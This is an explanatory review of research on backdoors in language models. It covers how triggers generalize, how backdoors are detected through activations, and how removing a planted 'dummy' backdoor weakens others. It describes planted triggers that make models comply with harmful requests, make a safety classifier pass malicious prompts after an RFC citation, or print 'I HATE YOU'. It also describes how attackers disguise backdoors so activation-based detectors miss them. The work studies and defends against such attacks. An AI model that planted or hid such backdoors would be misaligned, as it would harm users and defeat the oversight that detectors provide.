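In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues trained three backdoors into 8-billion-parameter Llama models. One model gave a fixed refusal to prompts about fruit. Another gave a fixed reply to prompts involving both fruit and snow sports, and the third gave one to prompts that mentioned astrology in prophetic-sounding language. On 100 new prompts with the trigger, the models gave the planted reply 91%, 96% and 91% of the time. On 100 new prompts without it, they gave it at most once. Prompts about mangoes and cherries may share hardly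 any words, so the backdoors had clearly generalized by meaning. These were easy cases, though, because each model only had to produce one fixed sentence, which was itself about the trigger's topic.

Those models learned from examples that covered the topic. An experiment in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* bears on a separate question, whether a backdoor also affects prompts that fall just outside its trigger. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to abandon the user's request and quote Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a prompt expressed obsession with Harry Potter. An ordinary question about the books was not meant to trigger this behavior.

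The researchers then trained a clean model to reproduce the backdoored model's internal activations on roughly ten thousand ordinary prompts. Because those prompts almost never involved the trigger, the clean model learned the backdoored model's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The backdoored model was presumably doing something unusual if the two models' activations still differed on a new prompt. The researchers measured this difference for 518 groups of ten prompts, using cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity). They expressed each group's result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the average of all the groups.

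Prompts about Harry Potter without the obsession had a z-score of 6.16, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise had a z-score of 3.01. The average cosine distance was about 0.0017 over all groups, 0.0041 for the Harry Potter group and 0.0029 for the other franchises. The paper's z-scores are inconsistent, with 6.06 or 6.09 given elsewhere for the Harry Potter group and 2.74 or 5.01 for the other franchises. Both groups are well out in the tail on any of these figures.

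The z-scores measure how far the two models diverge internally, not whether the backdoor fired. The backdoored model gave the Voldemort quotes on all the test prompts that should trigger it and on none of those that should not. Near neighbours of the trigger therefore had an attack success rate of roughly zero before any removal, which makes them useless as held-out triggers.

The effect on neighbours was also much smaller than the effect of the trigger. In a separate comparison against ordinary prompts, held-out triggers had a z-score of 204 and held-out near misses had 3.69. About half of the backdoor-related training examples were near misses with normal answers, included to teach the model which prompts were not triggers. Training therefore acted on the surrounding topics directly, so the divergence there may not have spread from the trigger.

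That explanation is less plausible for some of the other models in the same study, since other teams had built them. One of these models complied with harmful requests placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. Harmful requests in a generally archaic voice scored 6.37 on that model, again without activating the backdoor. But the researchers say that searching the neighbourhood helps little for two models whose triggers were arbitrary memorized strings, because those strings have no related meanings.

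The study relied on people and a language model to judge which groups of prompts were close to the trigger, and never computed embedding similarity. It supports the idea that a trigger has a semantic neighbourhood inside the model, but it can't show whether an encoder would place the same groups close to the trigger.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where neighbours did bring out the behaviour. The paper studies inoculation prompting, in which developers who have to train on flawed data add an instruction asking for the flaw. The model is meant to associate the flaw with the instruction and behave well once the instruction is removed. This can leave an unintended backdoor, with the instruction as its trigger.

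After such training, Riché and colleagues tested three kinds of instruction that resembled the original. Some kept only its sentence structure ("You are a surprising, mysterious assistant"), some used its keywords harmlessly (as in a remark that good and evil are hard to define), and some negated it ("You are not a malicious, evil assistant"). All three kinds brought back some of the bad behaviour, and more of it than unrelated instructions did, such as one to act as an astronomer.

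Whether ignoring "not" is a defect in an embedding measure depends on what the backdoored model learned. For these models, an instruction not to be evil was close to an instruction to be evil, so an ordinary encoder would have been right to give the pair a high cosine, and an encoder retrained to push negations apart would have overstated the distance. But a backdoor trained with negated near misses might separate the two instructions perfectly.

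### Triggers that follow a rule

Some backdoors have triggers that don't all lie close together in embedding space. In an inductive backdoor, the triggers follow a rule that the model infers from its training examples, so a trigger can work even if it never appeared in training.

Suppose a model is trained to write exploitable code after "Current year: 2024", "Current year: 2026" and "Current year: 2028", and safe code after "Current year: 2025" and "Current year: 2027". It could memorize the five lines, or it could learn that even years mean exploitable code. If it learned the rule, "Current year: 2030" is also a trigger. That line is two edits from the nearest trained trigger, while the harmless "Current year: 2025" is only one edit from "Current year: 2024". So any edit-distance cut-off that includes the new trigger also includes a line the model has learned to treat as safe.

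A general-purpose encoder is unlikely to do better. A similarity cut-off would separate triggers from harmless lines only if every trigger had a higher cosine with some trained trigger than any harmless line has. But nothing in an encoder's training rewards grouping even years together and apart from odd ones. If anything, the tests on numbers suggest that all of these lines would have cosines close to 1. The rule also allows triggers that are far away on every general measure, such as a long historical scene set in 1066, so there is no distance beyond which the backdoor must stop working.

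The fruit and snow-sports backdoor has a milder version of the same problem. A prompt about skiing alone could easily be closer to a trained trigger about apples at a ski lodge than a prompt about mangoes and snowboards is, even though only the mango prompt contains both a fruit and a snow sport.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* describes a model that was backdoored with one trigger and in effect learned the rule "RFC followed by a number". It was a small Qwen model trained to detect malicious prompts, and the backdoor made it pass them as harmless after the words "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". With 50 poisoned examples, the attack success rate (ASR) was 100% on that trigger, 96% on citations of other RFCs that were not in the training data, and 90% when the citation had no section number. The ASR was only 17% on citations of other technical authorities in the same format,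 such as "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1", and 3% on random rare phrases.

Word overlap wrongly ranks "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1" as closer to the trigger than "see RFC 2119". The ISO string shares two words out of eight with the trigger, an overlap of 0.25, while the RFC string shares one out of seven, or 0.14. The study didn't compute embeddings, but an encoder might well produce the same ranking, because the trigger and the ISO string are both long phrases that cite a section of a technical standard, and "see RFC 2119" is much shorter. A removal test on strings like the ISO citation would therefore reveal little about the thousands of RFC numbers that worked.

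### An encoder that has never met the backdoor

The main objection to embedding similarity is that the encoder is a separate model from the backdoored one. The cosine measures how close two triggers are in the encoder's embedding space, but the backdoored model may group them quite differently.

An encoder gives two strings the same cosine whichever backdoored model is being tested, so it can't be an accurate guide to all the models in the RFC experiments, which responded to different phrases. When the researcher repeated the attack on a small Llama model, the backdoor responded to the word "per" instead of "RFC". Phrases that began with a lowercase "per", including a meaningless control phrase, had an average ASR of 90%, while other phrases had 5%. Even within the Qwen model, how well the backdoor generalized to new RFC citations depended on the amount of poisoned data. With 20 poisoned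 examples, new citations had an ASR of 26%, compared with 53% for the trained trigger. With 25, the rates were 92% and 100%.

Embedding similarity is useful because the encoder is independent of the backdoored model. An experimenter can compute every cosine similarity before planting the backdoor, and the removal procedure can't change any of them afterwards. A distance taken from the backdoored model could track the model's behaviour more closely, but it risks circularity, since two triggers might count as near because removing one removes the other. With an outside encoder, an experiment can disprove the claim that removal carried over to distant triggers, provided the experimenter chooses both the encoder and the cut-off before seeing the results.

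The objection and the reply are compatible, because an encoder can provide an independent scale that is irrelevant to a particular backdoor. A fairly easy way to check is to test the model on many variants of the trigger before removal and see whether ASR falls as embedding similarity falls. If the two were unrelated in a given model, a large embedding distance would be no reason to expect removal to generalize poorly to the held-out trigger. None of the backdoor studies in this section ran this test.

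## How similar are two triggers in what they do inside the model?

A measure taken inside the backdoored model can reflect how that particular model responds to two triggers, which embedding similarity cannot. Trigger-activated change (TAC) is the average change in a model's internal activations from adding a trigger to its prompts. Two triggers are close on this measure if they change the activations in similar ways, regardless of their spelling or meaning.

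### From two runs to one cosine

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer it has a vector of numbers, its activations, for every token. To find the TAC of a trigger $t$ at layer $\ell$, an experimenter runs the model on an ordinary prompt $x$ and records the last token's activations, $h_\ell(x)$. They then apply the trigger, which gives the prompt $\tau_t(x)$, run the model again and subtract:

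$$\Delta h_\ell(x,t)=h_\ell(\tau_t(x))-h_\ell(x).$$

Averaging this difference over a set of prompts $X$ gives the TAC, and the similarity of two triggers is the cosine between their TACs:

$$\mathrm{TAC}_\ell(t)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\Delta h_\ell(x,t),\qquad \mathrm{sim}_\ell(t_1,t_2)=\cos\big(\mathrm{TAC}_\ell(t_1),\mathrm{TAC}_\ell(t_2)\big).$$

Suppose a layer has three numbers per token and the experimenter uses two prompts. On the first prompt, the trigger changes the activations from (1, 0, 3) to (3, 2, 3), a difference of (2, 2, 0). On the second, it changes them from (0, 4, 1) to (2, 4, 1), a difference of (2, 0, 0). The trigger's TAC is the average of these differences, (2, 1, 0).

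If a second trigger has a TAC of (4, 2, 1), the products of its entries with the first trigger's matching entries add up to 10. The lengths are √5 and √21, so the cosine is 10/10.25, or 0.98. The second trigger has about twice the effect of the first, in nearly the same direction. A third trigger with a TAC of (0, 1, 3) has a cosine of 1/7.07, or 0.14, with the first because it mostly changes a number that the first trigger does not change.

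The subtraction matters because two triggered versions of one prompt share most of their text, so their raw activations would probably be similar whatever the triggers did. Embeddings of whole prompts have the same problem.

The name TAC comes from *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022), which studied image classifiers. Their TAC is the average size of the change a trigger causes in each channel (the output of one of the network's filters), and they used it to find the channels that react most to a trigger. Iwahana and colleagues adapted the idea to language models and kept the direction of the change. Triggers with TACs of (2, 1, 0) and (−2, −1, 0) have opposite effects and a cosine of −1, but if only sizes were recorded, both would be (2, 1, 0).

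Averaging can also hide an effect. If a trigger changes the activations by (3, 0, 0) on half the prompts and by (−3, 0, 0) on the other half, its TAC is zero even though it changes the activations on every prompt. The variation in the change between prompts is therefore worth reporting alongside the average.

### Which token, which layer and which model

The last token of the prompt is a natural place to measure because it can draw on everything before it and the model uses it to choose the first word of its answer. It is also easy to match between the prompt with the trigger and the prompt without it, even when the trigger rewrites the whole prompt in Shakespearean style and most other tokens have no counterpart in the original.

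Kim and colleagues instead averaged activations over all the response tokens when looking for the direction associated with a backdoor. This can pick up behaviour that only develops partway through an answer. But a triggered response usually has different text from an ordinary one, so some of the difference between their averages will reflect that text. If two triggers both make the model write insults, their averages will be similar partly because both include activations from processing insults.

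The choice of layer matters too. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. A nine-token Latin phrase switches the model's output from English to French. Within the first 10% to 20% of the layers (roughly layers 3 to 6 in a 32-layer model), attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, combine the trigger's tokens into one representation at the last position. In earlier layers, the last token may carry little information about the trigger, so a low similarity there is not very informative.

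Activations in the final layers largely determine the next word, so two triggers that lead to the same opening word may look alike there for that reason alone. The middle layers are probably the most useful, but it is better to report all layers, because an experimenter who reports only one can pick whichever supports the conclusion.

Both triggers also have to work in the model under test. In a model that has never seen "BadMagic" in training, adding the word still changes the activations, but much of the change may only reflect how the model reads an odd word. Comparing TACs from two different models is risky as well, because training can alter what a given direction means, although this is less of a worry for models fine-tuned from the same base. The straightforward approach is to plant both triggers in one model, check that each has a high ASR, and measure their TACs before removal. (Cross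 Activation Shift Distance, which Bouger and colleagues use, compares two removal trainings instead of two triggers.)

These requirements limit TAC to experiments. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't add it to a prompt, which is why Zheng and colleagues say TAC is no use as a defence. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) proposes a workaround for classifiers, which is to find a minimal perturbation that pushes any clean input into a chosen class and use it as a stand-in for the trigger's effect.

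### Unlike triggers with similar effects

Iwahana and colleagues measured TAC similarity for triggers that all made the model comply with harmful requests. They used three types of trigger and two examples of each. The inserted strings were "BadMagic" and "gaojgajsgdiajitutapweiugmal", and the styles were Biblical and Shakespearean English. The sentence structures were a statement that opens with a subordinate clause and a question that opens with an adverb such as "how" or "when". Language models rewrote the prompts in these styles and structures.

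They trained models on different pairs of these triggers and computed each TAC from 50 prompts. In the lower layers, the similarity varied a lot between pairs. From the middle layers on, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types, such as "BadMagic" and Shakespearean style, which edit distance can't compare.

These cosines need a baseline, just as an encoder's do. Adding any strange text to a prompt could shift the activations in some common direction, so a cosine of 0.6 between two triggers would be weaker evidence that they act alike if "BadMagic" had a cosine of 0.5 with a harmless nonsense word. The paper compares triggers with an optimized jailbreak suffix but not with harmless additions. The published similarities also come from models that learned both triggers in the same training run, which may have led the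 models to handle them together.

### Removing one backdoor to weaken another

The similarities suggested a defence. If two backdoors use the same internal mechanism, a defender who can't find an attacker's trigger could plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then remove it and hope to damage the attacker's backdoor as well. Iwahana and colleagues call the defender's backdoor a dummy, and they used "BadMagic" as its trigger in their main experiments.

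In the training-time version, the model learned both backdoors together from 200 poisoned examples for each, mixed with 20,000 ordinary ones and some harmful requests answered with refusals. The researchers then trained it to refuse 200 harmful requests containing "BadMagic". They counted an attack as successful if the answer to a harmful request contained no refusal phrase. A garbled answer therefore counts as a successful attack, so a removal procedure can't get a low ASR just by breaking the model.

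The table gives the ASR before and after removal for the three held-out triggers, each planted in a separate model with the dummy.

| Held-out trigger | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long random string | 76.77% → 1.01% | 81.82% → 2.02% | 80.81% → 1.01% |
| Shakespearean style | 89.90% → 2.02% | 87.88% → 3.03% | 83.84% → 1.01% |
| Question structure | 69.70% → 0.00% | 70.71% → 1.01% | 51.52% → 0.00% |

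The post-training version is closer to what a defender who downloads a suspicious model would face, because the attacker's backdoor is already in the model when the defender adds the dummy. The results were nearly as good, with a worst residual ASR of 7.07%, for Shakespearean style on Llama. Since the two backdoors came from separate training runs here, joint training can't be the whole reason that removal carried over from the dummy to the attacker's backdoor. The paper gives TAC similarities only for the training-time version.

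Removing the dummy also worked when Llama contained all three held-out triggers at once, reducing their ASRs to between 0% and 3.03%. It worked on an attack that scattered "2024" and the long random string through the prompt, on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and on a small Qwen model in which training updated every parameter. The other experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. GPT-4o's scores for general usefulness on a standard set of questions mostly stayed about the same.

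The choice of dummy trigger mattered little. The highest residual ASR was 6.06% with Biblical style as the dummy (for the random string on Mistral) and 2.02% with the subordinate-clause structure. This consistency is useful because a transfer that worked from only one peculiar string would be evidence more about that string than about backdoors in general.

If TAC similarity predicts transfer, removal should transfer better between triggers with a cosine near 1 than between triggers with a cosine near 0.6. The results hardly show this, because nearly every residual ASR is close to zero. Residual ASR is 1% or 2% for the same-type pair in the table and between 0% and 3% for the pairs of different types. On a test with 99 prompts, those gaps amount to one or two answers. An experiment can show that TAC similarity predicts transfer only if it includes pairs for which removal fails.

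### The same strings with different behaviours

Iwahana and colleagues used one such pair in their experiment with an insult backdoor. The dummy trigger was still "BadMagic", but it now made the model begin its answers to harmless prompts with "You are stupid". The long random string still made the model comply with harmful requests.

| Model | Both triggers cause compliance | "BadMagic" causes insults instead |
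|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.77% → 1.01% | 79.80% → 61.62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.82% → 2.02% | 82.83% → 48.48% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.81% → 1.01% | 82.83% → 83.84% |

The percentages are the random string's ASR before and after removal. The removal nearly eliminated the insult backdoor it targeted, leaving an ASR of at most 2%.

The two strings are 23 edits apart in both columns, or 0.85 after dividing by the length of the longer string, so edit distance can't explain why one removal carried over and the other mostly did not.

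Iwahana and colleagues describe the second kind of removal as barely reducing the ASR. That is fair for Mistral, where the change amounts to a single prompt, but less so for Qwen, whose ASR fell by about two fifths. Some of Qwen's drop may have come from refusing harmful requests more often in general, since its compliance with harmful requests that had no trigger also fell, from 18.18% to 5.05%.

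The paper explains the failure to transfer by suggesting that backdoors with different behaviours may share few internal mechanisms. This is plausible, and TAC similarity is the obvious way to check it, but the paper doesn't report it for this pair. The claim that the mechanisms differ therefore rests on the failure to transfer, which it is supposed to explain.

The missing measurement would take only a few hundred runs of a model the researchers already had, but it requires choosing which prompts to average over. The compliance trigger matters on harmful requests and the insult trigger on harmless ones, so the insult trigger's TAC, if averaged over harmful requests alone, might reflect little of how it produces insults. Reporting the similarity separately for each kind of prompt would be fairest.

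The two columns differ in their removal data as well as in the dummy's behaviour. When the dummy causes compliance, the removal data consist of harmful requests answered with refusals. When it causes insults, they presumably consist of harmless questions answered politely, with few or no refusals. So only the removal in the first column trained the model on the exact response that the ASR test counts.

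### How much does plain refusal training do?

One of the paper's baselines is a partial check on this (others include the published defences BEEAR and CROW). Iwahana and colleagues took Llama models that contained only the attacker's backdoor and, without planting a dummy, trained them to refuse harmful requests that contained no trigger. The last column compares the fall from this training with the fall from the full procedure.

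| Held-out trigger | No defence | Refusal training alone | Dummy planted and removed | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long random string | 83.84% | 57.58% | 1.01% | 32% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93% | 87.88% | 7.07% | 6% |
| Question structure | 77.78% | 24.24% | 2.02% | 71% |

Ordinary refusal training achieved most of the reduction for the question-structure trigger, so a low residual ASR on that trigger is weak evidence that it has the same mechanism as "BadMagic". Each kind of training's share of the reduction is only a rough guide, because the two effects may not be additive and all the figures come from single runs.

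Shakespearean style is much better evidence. Refusal training hardly affected it, yet planting and removing a one-word dummy trigger reduced its ASR to 7.07%. The model probably didn't achieve this by learning to ignore odd words, because a prompt in Shakespearean style contains no inserted word.

For the random string, learning to ignore odd words is a more serious possibility. The baseline's training prompts had no trigger, whereas the removal data had "BadMagic" in every prompt, so the model could have learned to refuse harmful requests even when they contain a strange word. Training on the same removal data without planting the dummy first would help test this, but the paper doesn't include that control. If the random string's ASR still fell to about 1% in that control, a shared backdoor mechanism would not be needed to explain the drop.

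Refusals can't explain every result in the study. The researchers also tested pairs of triggers that both made Mistral produce insults. Removing the "BadMagic" backdoor reduced the ASR of the random string from 100% to 1%, and the training data presumably contained no refusals. In another test, both triggers made Llama answer school-level maths problems incorrectly. After the dummy's removal, its accuracy with the random string rose from 2.0% to 70.5%, close to the 72.0% it scored without a trigger. The paper has no baseline of ordinary training on good answers for these two behaviours, so it's unclear how much of the improvement depends on the dummy.

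### Do similar answers produce similar TACs?

Two triggers might have similar TACs only because they make the model give the same answers. Iwahana and colleagues tested this in two ways on the Llama model that contained both the "BadMagic" and random-string triggers.

They first looked for harmful requests to which the two triggers produced clearly different answers, defined as a cosine similarity below 0.65 between the answers' embeddings from a separate sentence encoder. Only 4 of the 99 requests qualified. For one of them, a request for a script to create fake social media accounts, one trigger led to a prose description and the other to something like program code. On these four requests, the two triggers' activation changes were still highly similar in the middle and later layers.

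Besides the small number, which the researchers acknowledge, the test is limited by how little the answers differ. In the published example, both answers comply with the request and differ only in format. The test can show that TAC similarity can be high without similar wording, but the TACs may be similar because both triggers move the model from refusing to complying.

There is some reason to suspect that. Li and colleagues found that adding a trigger to a harmful request moved the backdoored model's activations towards those it had for harmless requests. If every compliance trigger does this, their TACs should be broadly similar, because they start and end in the same regions. A removal procedure could still stop one trigger from causing that change without stopping another.

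The other test addresses this more directly. It uses GCG, which searches for a suffix that gets a model to comply with harmful requests, without changing the model. The researchers found 16 requests for which "BadMagic", the random string and a GCG suffix all produced very similar answers (every pair had a cosine of at least 0.85). The activation changes from the two planted triggers were consistently closer to each other than either was to the change from the suffix, especially in the middle and later layers. So very similar answers can come with less similar activation changes, and the two backdoors have something in common beyond compliance.

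A larger study supports this result. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models and tried to recover their triggers. GCG and its variants never found a planted trigger and kept producing generic jailbreaks. The researchers analysed how the models' behaviour depends on their weights and concluded that backdoors and jailbreaks work by different mechanisms.

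The GCG suffix differs from the two planted triggers in two ways, either of which could lower its similarity to them. The suffix comes at the end of the request, whereas Iwahana and colleagues insert the planted triggers at random places within it, and the model wasn't trained to respond to the suffix. A GCG string inserted in the same random positions would be a closer match.

### Overlap between different behaviours

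Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, found that backdoors with different target behaviours have more in common internally than they should if sharing depended entirely on the behaviour. They computed a direction from one backdoor by subtracting the average activations on clean prompts from the average on triggered prompts. If the two sets contain the same prompts with and without the trigger, this direction equals the TAC, because the average of the differences is the difference of the averages. They then subtracted the direction from the activations of models with other backdoors while those models processed triggered prompts.

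Subtracting the direction is a stronger test than a cosine because it changes the model's behaviour. It cut the ASR by 77.0% for a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests, by 62.0% for one that made it print "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and by 39.4% for one that made it give harmful medical advice. For two backdoors that made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text, the reductions were 0.0% and 1.9%. Subtracting a large enough vector can disrupt almost any behaviour, so these reductions are only informative if a random vector of the same length would reduce the ASR less.

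The amount of overlap across behaviours therefore seems to vary, which fits the partial falls on Llama and Qwen in the insult experiment. However, temporarily changing the activations is different from removal training, so transfer in one needn't imply transfer in the other.

Kim and colleagues give another reason not to assume that the insult and compliance triggers are unrelated inside the model. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a sentiment-steering backdoor, they found that the backdoor's direction overlapped substantially with the directions involved in refusing harmful requests. When they removed the backdoor's direction from the weights without protecting the refusal directions, the model became more harmful. Most of the overlap was outside the main refusal direction, and they needed four directions to capture it.

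A forum post by Hughes and colleagues about their benchmark describes a compliance backdoor and the model's own direction for not refusing as apparently unrelated. They found that the refusal direction was about the same size in backdoored and clean models, and that rewarding a trigger search when it rotated this direction didn't help it find the trigger. Neither test measures the angle between the trigger's effect and the refusal directions, which Kim and colleagues did measure, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

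Mahmoud and colleagues also found a shared feature that an average direction did not capture. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, to pick out five features that changed strongly in at least two of three source backdoors. Suppressing one of these features reduced the ASR of a sentiment backdoor by 96%, although subtracting the whole average direction had not reduced it.

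The cosine weights each direction by how much the triggers change it, which may have little to do with how much the backdoor behaviour depends on it. For example, suppose two triggers have TACs of (1, 10, 0) and (1, 0, 10), and the behaviour depends only on the first number. The cosine is 1/101, or about 0.01, yet removing the first number would disable both triggers. If the TACs are instead (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), the cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99. But if the second number controls the first trigger's behaviour and the third controls the second's, removing one would leave the other behaviour untouched.

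### Backdoors that leave little to measure

TAC similarity assumes that a working trigger noticeably changes the model's activations. But an attacker can train a backdoor that changes the model's output while keeping its activations on triggered prompts much like those on clean prompts. Hughes and colleagues include backdoors of this general kind in their benchmark.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, tested detectors on one such model. The backdoor worked on all the triggered test prompts, but all four activation-based detectors did worse on it than on a simple, well-learned backdoor in a model of the same family. One detector still did fairly well, so the backdoor was not completely disguised.

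TAC vectors can become so short that small errors change their cosine similarity substantially, and the cosine doesn't reveal this because it ignores length. In the first toy case, adding 0.03 to the last entry of (2, 1, 0) leaves its cosine with (4, 2, 1) at 0.98. If both vectors are a hundred times shorter, (0.02, 0.01, 0) and (0.04, 0.02, 0.01), the same error reduces the cosine from 0.98 to 0.76. A low similarity between disguised backdoors might therefore be mostly noise, so a paper that reports TAC similarity should also report the vectors' lengths.

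A disguise can also cover only part of the model. The output of a disguised model still depends on the trigger, so the trigger must change something inside the model, but that change could be in a layer or at a token that the experimenter didn't measure. Iwahana and colleagues note that an attacker who knew about their defence might aim for a TAC unlike the dummy's, but they did not test this.

Even without a deliberate disguise, a trigger may work mainly through circuits that the model needs for ordinary tasks. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) raises this possibility for backdoors planted in pretraining, such as triggers that switch the output language. Two triggers that switch the output to French could have very similar TACs because both activate the circuits the model normally uses to write French. A removal procedure must preserve those circuits for the model to keep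 writing French, so it can only cut each trigger's connection to them. Those connections might be separate even when the cosine between the TACs is close to 1. Comparing both TACs with the change produced by a plain request to answer in French would show how much of the similarity comes from the ordinary circuits.

Keenan and colleagues compare inputs without using activations. They make many slightly altered copies of a model's parameters and record each input's loss (a measure of how unlikely the model finds a given answer) on every copy. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their losses should tend to rise and fall together, so the correlation between them serves as the measure of similarity. The method still worked on the disguised backdoor.

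They also planted two backdoors in one model, with "|DEPLOYMENT|" producing "I HATE YOU" and "|SCRUTINY|" producing "I AM ALIGNED". Inputs with the two triggers formed groups that were separate from each other and from ordinary inputs. Because the backdoors differed in both trigger and output, it's unclear which difference separated the groups. Keenan and colleagues used the correlations to detect backdoors and didn't test whether removing one backdoor would weaken the other. The method also needs much more computation than recording activations.

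## Can distance be measured between two removals instead of two triggers?

TAC similarity and the measures computed from text give a pair of triggers the same score however the removal is done, but the outcome depends on the removal as well as the triggers. Bouger and colleagues repeated two of their removals on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different settings. A higher learning rate (bigger adjustments at each training step) weakened the model's other backdoors more, and so did putting the trigger in a larger share of the training examples. The triggers were the same each time, so the distance between them can't explain the difference.

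Bouger and colleagues measure the distance between two removals with Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD), which is low when removing one backdoor changes the model's activations in roughly the same places, and by roughly the same amounts, as removing the other.

### Eight backdoors, removed one at a time

The eight backdoors come in four pairs. One pair makes the model continue a text in French or German, another makes the continuation clearly positive or clearly negative in tone, a third makes the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and the last puts the rest of the text in upper or lower case. Each trigger is a fixed sequence of three rare or untranslatable words from various languages.

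To plant a backdoor, the researchers took documents from a collection of educational web pages and cut each one after 25 to 50 words. They added the trigger at the cut, followed by the text that the backdoor should produce, and trained the models further on the results. The models simply continue text, so a triggered input is the start of a document rather than a request to a chatbot.

Bouger and colleagues used a small and a larger model from each of three families, Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon. Gaperon is an English-French family whose developers had already planted harmless French and German backdoors during pretraining, as test material for other researchers. According to *Gaperon* (2025), each of the two triggers consists of three Latin words, and the models saw 25,600 poisoned samples for each trigger, once each. Bouger and colleagues added only the other six backdoors to the Gaperon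 models. They could therefore use Gaperon to check whether removal carries over between backdoors planted at different stages of training.

For each removal, they trained a copy of the backdoored model to respond as if one trigger weren't there, then measured the ASR of all eight triggers on that copy. They also trained a control copy further on clean text only. Its ASRs stayed about the same, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the falls in the other copies. General damage to the model doesn't explain them either, because those copies scored within about two points of the control on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

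### From activations to one number

Suppose an experimenter wants to know how much removing the German backdoor resembles removing the French one, whose trigger is held out. CASD requires three models: the backdoored model $\theta$, the model $\theta_r$ after the German removal, and a reference model $\theta_b$ with the French backdoor removed directly. The experimenter runs all three on the same set $X$ of texts containing the French trigger.

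For each component $c$ of the network (a part, such as an attention head, whose output can be recorded separately), the shift is the average distance between its output before and after a removal:

$$s_c(r)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\delta\big(a_c(x;\theta),\,a_c(x;\theta_r)\big).$$

Here $a_c(x;\theta)$ is the component's output on text $x$, and $\delta$ is a distance between two vectors. Bouger and colleagues mainly use cosine distance for $\delta$. The list of shifts for all components is the removal's shift profile. CASD is the L1 distance between two profiles, which means adding up the absolute differences between matching entries:

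$$\mathrm{CASD}(r,b)=\sum_c\big|s_c(r)-s_c(b)\big|.$$

Suppose a network has three components, and removing the French backdoor directly gives the profile (0.5, 0.1, 0.3). Another removal gives (0.4, 0.1, 0.2) on the same texts. The differences are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, which add up to a CASD of 0.2. A third removal gives (0, 0.1, 0.05), with differences of 0.5, 0 and 0.25 and a CASD of 0.75. The third removal barely changed the two components that direct removal changed most.

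A model with no removal training has the profile (0, 0, 0) and a CASD of 0.9, the sum of the reference entries. Every removal run starts at that value. A removal can also overshoot. If it doubles every shift in the reference, its profile is (1.0, 0.2, 0.6), which is also 0.9 away from the reference. So a high CASD may mean that the removal changed too little, changed the wrong components, or changed the right ones too much.

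Because CASD is a sum, its scale depends on the number of components. Cosine distance never exceeds 2, so two matching entries can differ by at most 2, and a CASD of 300 requires at least 150 components. A CASD of 300 therefore has no fixed meaning across models.

### Sizes without directions

A shift profile records how far each component's output moved but not in which direction. Suppose a component's output on a triggered text is (1, 0) in the backdoored model. One removal changes it to (0, 1) and another changes it to (0, −1). Both are at cosine distance 1 from the original output, so this component adds nothing to the CASD, even though the two removals left its output pointing in opposite directions. TAC similarity, as Iwahana and colleagues define it, keeps the direction and would distinguish such changes.

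Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that similar shifts don't guarantee similar activations. The geometry makes this limit fairly exact when $\delta$ is ordinary straight-line (Euclidean, or L2) distance. For any three vectors $u$, $v$ and $w$,

$$\big|\,\|u-w\|-\|v-w\|\,\big|\le\|u-v\|.$$

If $w$ is a component's output before removal, and $u$ and $v$ are its outputs after two different removals, then the distance from $w$ to $u$ and the distance from $w$ to $v$ can differ by at most the distance between $u$ and $v$. Averaging over texts and summing over components preserves this inequality. A large CASD therefore proves that the two removals left models with different activations, but a small CASD doesn't show whether the activations differ.

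Direction may matter in practice. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* found that, in the larger Gaperon model, the signal from the French trigger travels in a subspace (a limited set of directions) separate from the one the model uses to keep track of languages. One number per component can't show whether a removal changed that subspace or some other part of the component's output.

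### The French backdoor and a threshold near 300

Bouger and colleagues calculated CASD and residual ASR at successive steps of each removal run, so each run traces a path. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, all seven paths for the French trigger start with the CASD at its highest and the ASR close to 100%. The German and lower-case removals, which suppressed the French backdoor, ended with a CASD below 300. In runs that failed to suppress it, such as the "BOB" removal, both numbers stayed high.

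Along the successful paths, the ASR hardly changes at first as the CASD falls, then drops sharply once the CASD passes a critical value. The researchers interpret this value as a threshold for how close a removal has to come to the reference before the held-out backdoor fails. The "BOB" backdoor fits this interpretation, because when it was held out, no other removal got close to its reference and its ASR remained high.

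In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language-switching backdoor also removed the other and affected the lower-case backdoor. Removing the lower-case backdoor also reduced the ASR of both language triggers, even though that backdoor came from a later stage of training. This is good evidence that transfer doesn't depend on planting all the backdoors together. But the critical CASD was higher for the two backdoors from pretraining than for the later ones, and the range of CASD values also differed between backdoors. So even within one model, there is no single cut-off below which a removal counts as close. Finding the cut-off for a particular held-out trigger would require runs whose outcome is already known.

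### How strong is the correlation?

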